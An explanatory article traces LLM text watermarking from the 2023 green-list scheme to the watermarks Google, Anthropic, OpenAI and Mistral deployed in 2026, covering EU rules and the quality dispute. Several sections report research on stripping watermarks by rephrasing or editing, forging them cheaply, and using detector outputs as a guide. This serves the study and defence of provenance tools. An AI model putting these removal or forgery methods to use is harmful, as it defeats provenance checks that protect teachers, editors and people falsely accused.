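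The result applies to every watermarking scheme, including those with secret keys and those not yet invented. In an experiment with the green-list watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the altered texts only slightly worse than the originals.

The second assumption is harder to check. The theorem bounds the number of changes by how long a series of random changes takes to spread over all good answers, and nobody has calculated that time for real prose. The assumption fails for some prompts, such as a mathematical problem with only one correct answer in the required format. Zhang and colleagues reply that such an answer cannot carry a watermark anyway.

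The theorem is compatible with the earlier results because Zhao and colleagues limit the number of edits, and the graduate students kept the meaning and some of the wording. Weak watermarks also remain possible, and Zhang and colleagues list several uses for them. A developer could exclude copied machine text from training data, a school could make cheating less convenient, and anyone could trace an unaltered passage.

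### Open models in 2026

In 2023, Kirchenbauer et al. assumed that an attacker could use public models, but that these were "much weaker than the watermarked model", so rewriting a watermarked text with one would make the text worse. They added that an attacker with an equally strong model would not need the watermarked one.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now close to the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long they take to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about four months in September, when the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on an index of general ability.

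Open models' lag of three or four months on hard benchmarks hardly matters for essays, reviews or news stories. The 2023 assumption that anyone removing the mark has only a weaker model therefore no longer holds for ordinary prose. People who want unmarked text can have an open model write it, or have one rewrite a marked draft with little loss of quality. The follow-up study had already dropped the assumption, since it used GPT-3.5 to rewrite texts from a weaker 7-billion-parameter model. The mark often survived, but the theorem gives little reason to expect it to survive repeated rewriting.

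### Forged marks

*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) reports forging the watermarks of leading schemes for under $50, with an average success rate of over 80%. The p-value is valid only if the writer knew nothing about the green lists, and a forger knows something about them. When someone is accused on the basis of a watermark, a p-value of one in a billion can therefore rule out coincidence but not forgery. Even a genuine watermark shows only that a model produced the wording, not who asked for it or why.

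Kirchenbauer and colleagues urged caution about using the watermark in schools, because a false accusation seriously harms a student and a correct one does little for the student's learning. They thought it was better suited to filtering spam and fake news, where it could be one signal among several.

### Whether a detector can be public

Recent evaluations suggest that attackers can often remove a watermark without access to its detector. Providers usually keep detectors private for fear that attackers would use them as a guide, but this gives little protection against attacks that don't need one. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on six families of watermarks and counted a removal as successful only if the text also passed an automatic quality check. By this measure, the method that removed the most marks did worse than plain rewriting by a language model. In a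 case study of green-list watermarks, attacks that first recovered information about the lists often did worse than the best general rewriting. Secrecy still matters for preventing forgery. The detector accepted 98 to 100% of the texts from one forgery method, and 47 to 64% also passed the quality check.

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much a detector would add to the risk in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*. The table shows the share of their attacks that succeeded against the green-list watermark with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The marked texts averaged about 360 tokens.

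| What the attacker can see | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by editing 10% of words | Forgery by rephrasing | Forgery by editing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 90.1% | 8.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 96.1% | 10.7% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| A score for every token | 100% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 1.3% |

Rephrasing without help from a detector removed the watermark in nine out of ten cases, even though the rephrasing model was less than half the size of the model that wrote the text. This is a much worse result for the watermark than in the 2023 follow-up. These experiments used three tokens of context, which probably explains part of the difference. A success rate at a strict threshold is also a harsher measure than the AUC. Light editing mostly failed to remove the watermark, so it remains useful against people who change only a few words.

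Access to a detector that returns only a yes-or-no verdict raises an attacker's success rate at removing the watermark by a few percentage points and leaves the success rate for forging it near zero. Returning scores for individual tokens is far more dangerous, and Milis and colleagues found that returning the exact p-value is about as risky. A provider that opened its detector to everyone would therefore do best to return only the verdict and limit the number of queries.

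Milis and colleagues also propose splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing only one. The program picks one of the keys at random for each token, so both halves of the signal should be about equally strong in an unedited text. Someone who uses the public detector to guide their edits changes mainly the public half, and the provider can test for the imbalance.

They tested the split most thoroughly on a watermark based on Aaronson's rule. Even when the public detector revealed token scores, the provider caught most of the forgeries by attackers who ignored the second key. But attackers who tried to keep the two halves in balance got up to 45% of their forgeries past both checks. When the detector gave only a verdict, similarly careful attempts to remove the watermark were about as successful as attempts without a detector.

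## 2023 to 2026: from the paper to disclosure law and deployed watermarks

In July 2023, half a year after the green-list paper appeared, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised watermarks or other ways of tracing AI-generated content for audio and visual material, but not for text.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further by including text in its definition of watermarking and requiring the Department of Commerce to report on ways of labelling and detecting synthetic content. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published the resulting survey, AI 100-4, in November 2024. The survey imposed no duties, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Neither the commitments nor the order mentions the green list or any other particular algorithm, so neither shows any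 sign of the Maryland paper's influence.

California passed a law on marking AI-generated content in 2024. It covers images, video and audio, but not text. This disappointed Aaronson, who had hoped the state would solve a problem that had already stopped OpenAI from deploying a text watermark.

### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI already had Kirchner's working prototype of Aaronson's sampling rule. According to Aaronson, the company's leaders decided against using it mainly because they feared customers might dislike the idea and move to a competitor that didn't watermark. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said it had prioritized tools for audiovisual content.

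A company that watermarks its text when others don't can reasonably fear losing users, and most of the benefit goes to teachers, editors and other people who may not be its customers. A rule that binds every provider removes much of this disadvantage, although people can still switch to an open model without a watermark.

### SynthID-Text

Google went ahead without such a rule. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, described a watermark called SynthID-Text in *Nature* in October 2024, by which time Gemini was already using it. The method chooses each token by a knockout tournament:

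1. The program draws a number of candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities. The same token can appear several times.
2. The secret key and the last few tokens assign a 0 or a 1 to every token in the vocabulary.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. A candidate with a 1 beats one with a 0, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The winners go through to the next round, which has a fresh set of zeros and ones, until one candidate is left.

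The tokens with a 1 in any round resemble a green list with γ = 0.5, but the tournament favours them differently. If their total probability is G, one round multiplies each of their probabilities by 2 − G and every other token's probability by 1 − G. Suppose again that two words have probabilities of 80% and 20%, and exactly one of them has a 1. The first word's probability becomes 96% if it has the 1 and 64% if it doesn't, which averages to 80%. With the green-list boost at δ = 2, the average was 66%. SynthID-Text in this form is therefore distortion-free, like Aaronson's rule.

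A single round leaves only a weak signal, so the standard version uses 30. The program applies the formula to the whole vocabulary 30 times and draws one token from the result, because drawing the candidates themselves would require about a billion of them per token. The detector recomputes the zeros and ones for each token and averages them. The average is about one half for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

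The *Nature* paper used the green-list scheme as a benchmark. It tested SynthID-Text with two-candidate matches against Aaronson's rule, and tested a stronger version, which distorts the probabilities, against the green-list boost. SynthID-Text was easier to detect in both comparisons, and text quality was equal in the second. By then the green-list scheme had become the standard example of a watermark that trades text quality for a stronger signal, but Google's design comes from the family that does not make this trade.

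Google also tested the distortion-free version on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, comparing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of marked and unmarked answers. It found no statistically significant difference, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure of prose, since few people would rate an answer because its wording was slightly worse. But the Gemini test was large enough that it would probably have revealed any damage ordinary users cared about.

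### The European rules

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Recital 133, which explains the duty, lists watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints as possible techniques. As Adobe Experience League's *The AI watermark paradox* points out, the Act prescribes no single algorithm, and the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible.

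The law therefore adopted the general idea of a watermark rather than the green list. Fewer methods work for text than the recital suggests, because metadata disappears when someone copies a paragraph from a chat window into an email. China's labelling rules have this weakness because they put hidden labels in file metadata.

The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment to the Act extended the deadline to 2 December for systems already on the market, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). A company that builds a product on someone else's model can rely on the model developer's mark but remains responsible for complying.

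A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet the duty. Anthropic signed it in July 2026 and says it has around 190 signatories. Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the drafting, says the drafters discussed with the major providers how short a text can be before marking stops making sense, and set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. She also maintains that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts (her account is summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Detection is also hard in such texts.

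### Claude's watermark and the dispute over prose

Anthropic announced on 11 August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text. Older models were to follow in the coming months. The mark is part of the model's service, so it also appears in text from other companies' products built on Claude, as Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains. It applies worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to one region.

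The company did not explain how the watermark worked in its announcement. Three days later it said that the watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text, which belongs to a family of methods that goes back to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. It credited both and did not mention the green list.

Some users worried about text they had written themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude to clean up or translate a press release could stamp it with an AI signature. Anthropic notes that proofreading leaves nearly all the words as the person wrote them, so there may be too few corrections for the watermark to be detectable, but in a translation Claude chooses every word.

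The angriest response came from John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) considered it unacceptable for a writing tool to give up any clarity or quality for hidden clues about a text's origin. He explained his reasoning the next day in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*. Language models use randomness because always choosing the most likely word produces worse prose. A watermark uses randomness for a different purpose, so Gruber believed it must make the text at least slightly worse. Anthropic had admitted that code carries less of the watermark because code has to be exact, and Gruber argued that good prose has to be exact too.

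Aaronson replied that readers cannot tell pseudorandom choices from truly random ones. There is also no original text for the watermark to spoil, because the program draws one text from many possible ones. This answers the argument from purpose, since the reason for a draw doesn't affect its odds. If every possible answer keeps its probability, averaged over the keys, the average quality also stays the same, however strictly one measures it. The comparison with code doesn't support the objection. When the model gives the right word nearly all the probability, a distortion-free method almost always writes that word. When the model splits the probability equally between two words and one is worse, an ordinary draw would also pick the worse one half the time.

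The guarantee holds on average over all keys, but a provider uses particular ones. With a fixed key, a large set of answers will probably be less varied, though each answer should read as well as before. Anthropic says its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it published no figures. Gruber's request for examples was fair, even if the theory behind the complaint was wrong.

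The Maryland paper had a part in this quarrel because its scheme still shaped how people pictured text watermarks in 2026, including one that worked differently. A commenter on Aaronson's blog traced Gruber's understanding to declaude's *How AI text watermarking works*, an illustrated guide that Gruber had linked to. The guide calls the green list "the classic recipe", builds its demonstration on it, and mentions only briefly that Google's method works differently. A reader could easily conclude that every watermark tilts the odds towards certain words. Gruber's suspicion would have had some basis if it had been about a green-list watermark.

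### textGrain

OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026 with its own method, textGrain. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) presents textGrain as a response to the AI Act and describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex was to carry the watermark in the EU within weeks. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its programming interface can switch it on anywhere in the world, but it is off by default.

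Once the key and context are fixed, Aaronson's rule fully determines the next token, so the same prompt can keep producing the same answer. textGrain leaves some of the choice to ordinary randomness. Fan (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reports that Xiang Li, the first author of textGrain's technical report, explained the idea to a Chinese science newspaper using a sentence about the weather. If "warm" and "cold" are equally likely, half the keys could raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half could lower it to 30%. The average over all keys is still 50%, but each key produces a bias that the detector can look for.

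An entropy budget, β, limits the tilt by setting the largest share of the entropy that the watermark may use. In Li's example, the choice between the two words starts with 1 bit of entropy, and a 70–30 split leaves about 0.88 bits, so the watermark uses about 12% of the entropy. Aaronson's rule would use all of it.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the full procedure for one token:

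1. The key and the preceding tokens split the vocabulary into blocks. They also fill a table with pseudorandom numbers, with one row for each block and a fixed number of columns.
2. The program divides each block's probability among the columns, giving as much as it can to the cells with high numbers. Every column must receive the same total, and the budget limits how much the columns can differ from one another.
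3. The program selects one column at random, in a way that the detector can reproduce, and draws a block with the probabilities in that column.
4. It draws a token from the block in proportion to the model's own probabilities.

The second step only divides up existing probability, so averaging over the columns restores the model's original odds. The detector rebuilds the tables, looks up each token's number and adds up a score that grows with those numbers.

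The green list has a traceable influence on textGrain, a deployed watermark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee describe textGrain as combining the green list's randomness with the unbiasedness of Aaronson's rule. They add that its technical report builds on the debiased green list from a paper by Xie and colleagues, including Li. textGrain keeps the 2023 scheme's vocabulary split but drops the constant boost to the green logits.

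In predictable text, textGrain's mark can be harder to detect than the one left by Aaronson's rule. Let Δ be the probability that the next token is not the model's first choice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove that, with a fixed number of columns, the length needed to detect textGrain in unedited text grows like 1/Δ² as Δ shrinks. For Aaronson's rule, the best possible test needs a length that grows only like 1/Δ. The simple sum of scores that Aaronson proposed also needs a length that grows like 1/Δ², so the gap matters less if a provider uses that test. The disadvantage of textGrain comes from the fixed number of columns, not the entropy budget. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee construct another unbiased scheme that uses the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

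OpenAI's own tests allowed a false positive rate of 1%. According to Rijo, the detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on psychology. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which leaves less choice of wording. At the European code's 200-token threshold, the detector would therefore miss about one marked passage in five, even on a favourable subject and without any editing.

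Editing does much more damage. Fan reports that in a test on 400-token texts, detection fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. If the scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, these rates correspond to average z-scores of about 3.7, 2.7 and 1.4. The simple dilution model for the green list predicts similar values with two or three tokens of context. The new sampling method thus seems to have done little about a weakness that Kirchenbauer and colleagues faced in 2023. Li expects textGrain to catch mainly people who copy and paste text without changing it.

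OpenAI found no meaningful loss of quality when it ran its Astra model with the watermark on several benchmarks. It also said that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it had tried, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that the company gave no figures for the comparison.

The French company Mistral reached a different ranking on 2 December, the day the transition period for older systems ended. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* presents another distortion-free watermark, based on Aaronson's rule. It restores variety by choosing one of several hidden sets of keys for each request. With a false positive target of 0.1%, its detector caught 91 to 95% of watermarked outputs of 256 tokens, more than SynthID-Text and textGrain did when Mistral matched them for loss of variety. Mistral and OpenAI each found their own method better than its rivals, so neither result settles which is best.

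Mistral describes the green list as an early method that biases the text. Milis and colleagues describe the watermarks now in production at Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as distortion-free. These companies chose differently from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who had accepted a small bias in return for a simple and strong signal.

### Who can use the detectors

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted a mark that people could detect without access to the model. The deployed methods allow this in principle, but the detector needs the secret key, so the provider decides who can check a text.

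| Provider | Watermark | Text that carries it | Access to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's output | Heavily restricted |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | New Claude models worldwide, with older ones to follow | Promised in August 2026 through a programming interface |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, and elsewhere if developers switch it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations, case by case |

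Google's restrictions made its watermark of little use to the academics who kept asking Aaronson how to tell whether students were cheating. He mostly sends them to Pangram, a commercial detector that looks for patterns typical of model-written text and needs no watermark. Anthropic's plan is the most open of the three, but the company was still working out the details when it announced the plan.

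OpenAI's detector reports only whether it has found an OpenAI watermark, and gives no information about the user or the conversation. The company kept it off the public web because it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. Li gave Fan another reason: anyone with unlimited access could keep rewriting a text until the watermark disappeared. Measurements by Milis and colleagues suggest that this danger is modest when a detector returns only a verdict. The risk of false accusations is a better argument for caution, especially at a false positive rate of 1%.

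Gruber also objected to the secrecy. In Gruber's view, a useful watermark is one that anybody can check. The objection would apply even to a distortion-free watermark that had no effect on quality. Each provider also has its own key, so someone who doesn't know which model wrote a text has to try every provider's detector. Negative results from all of them still don't show that a person wrote it.
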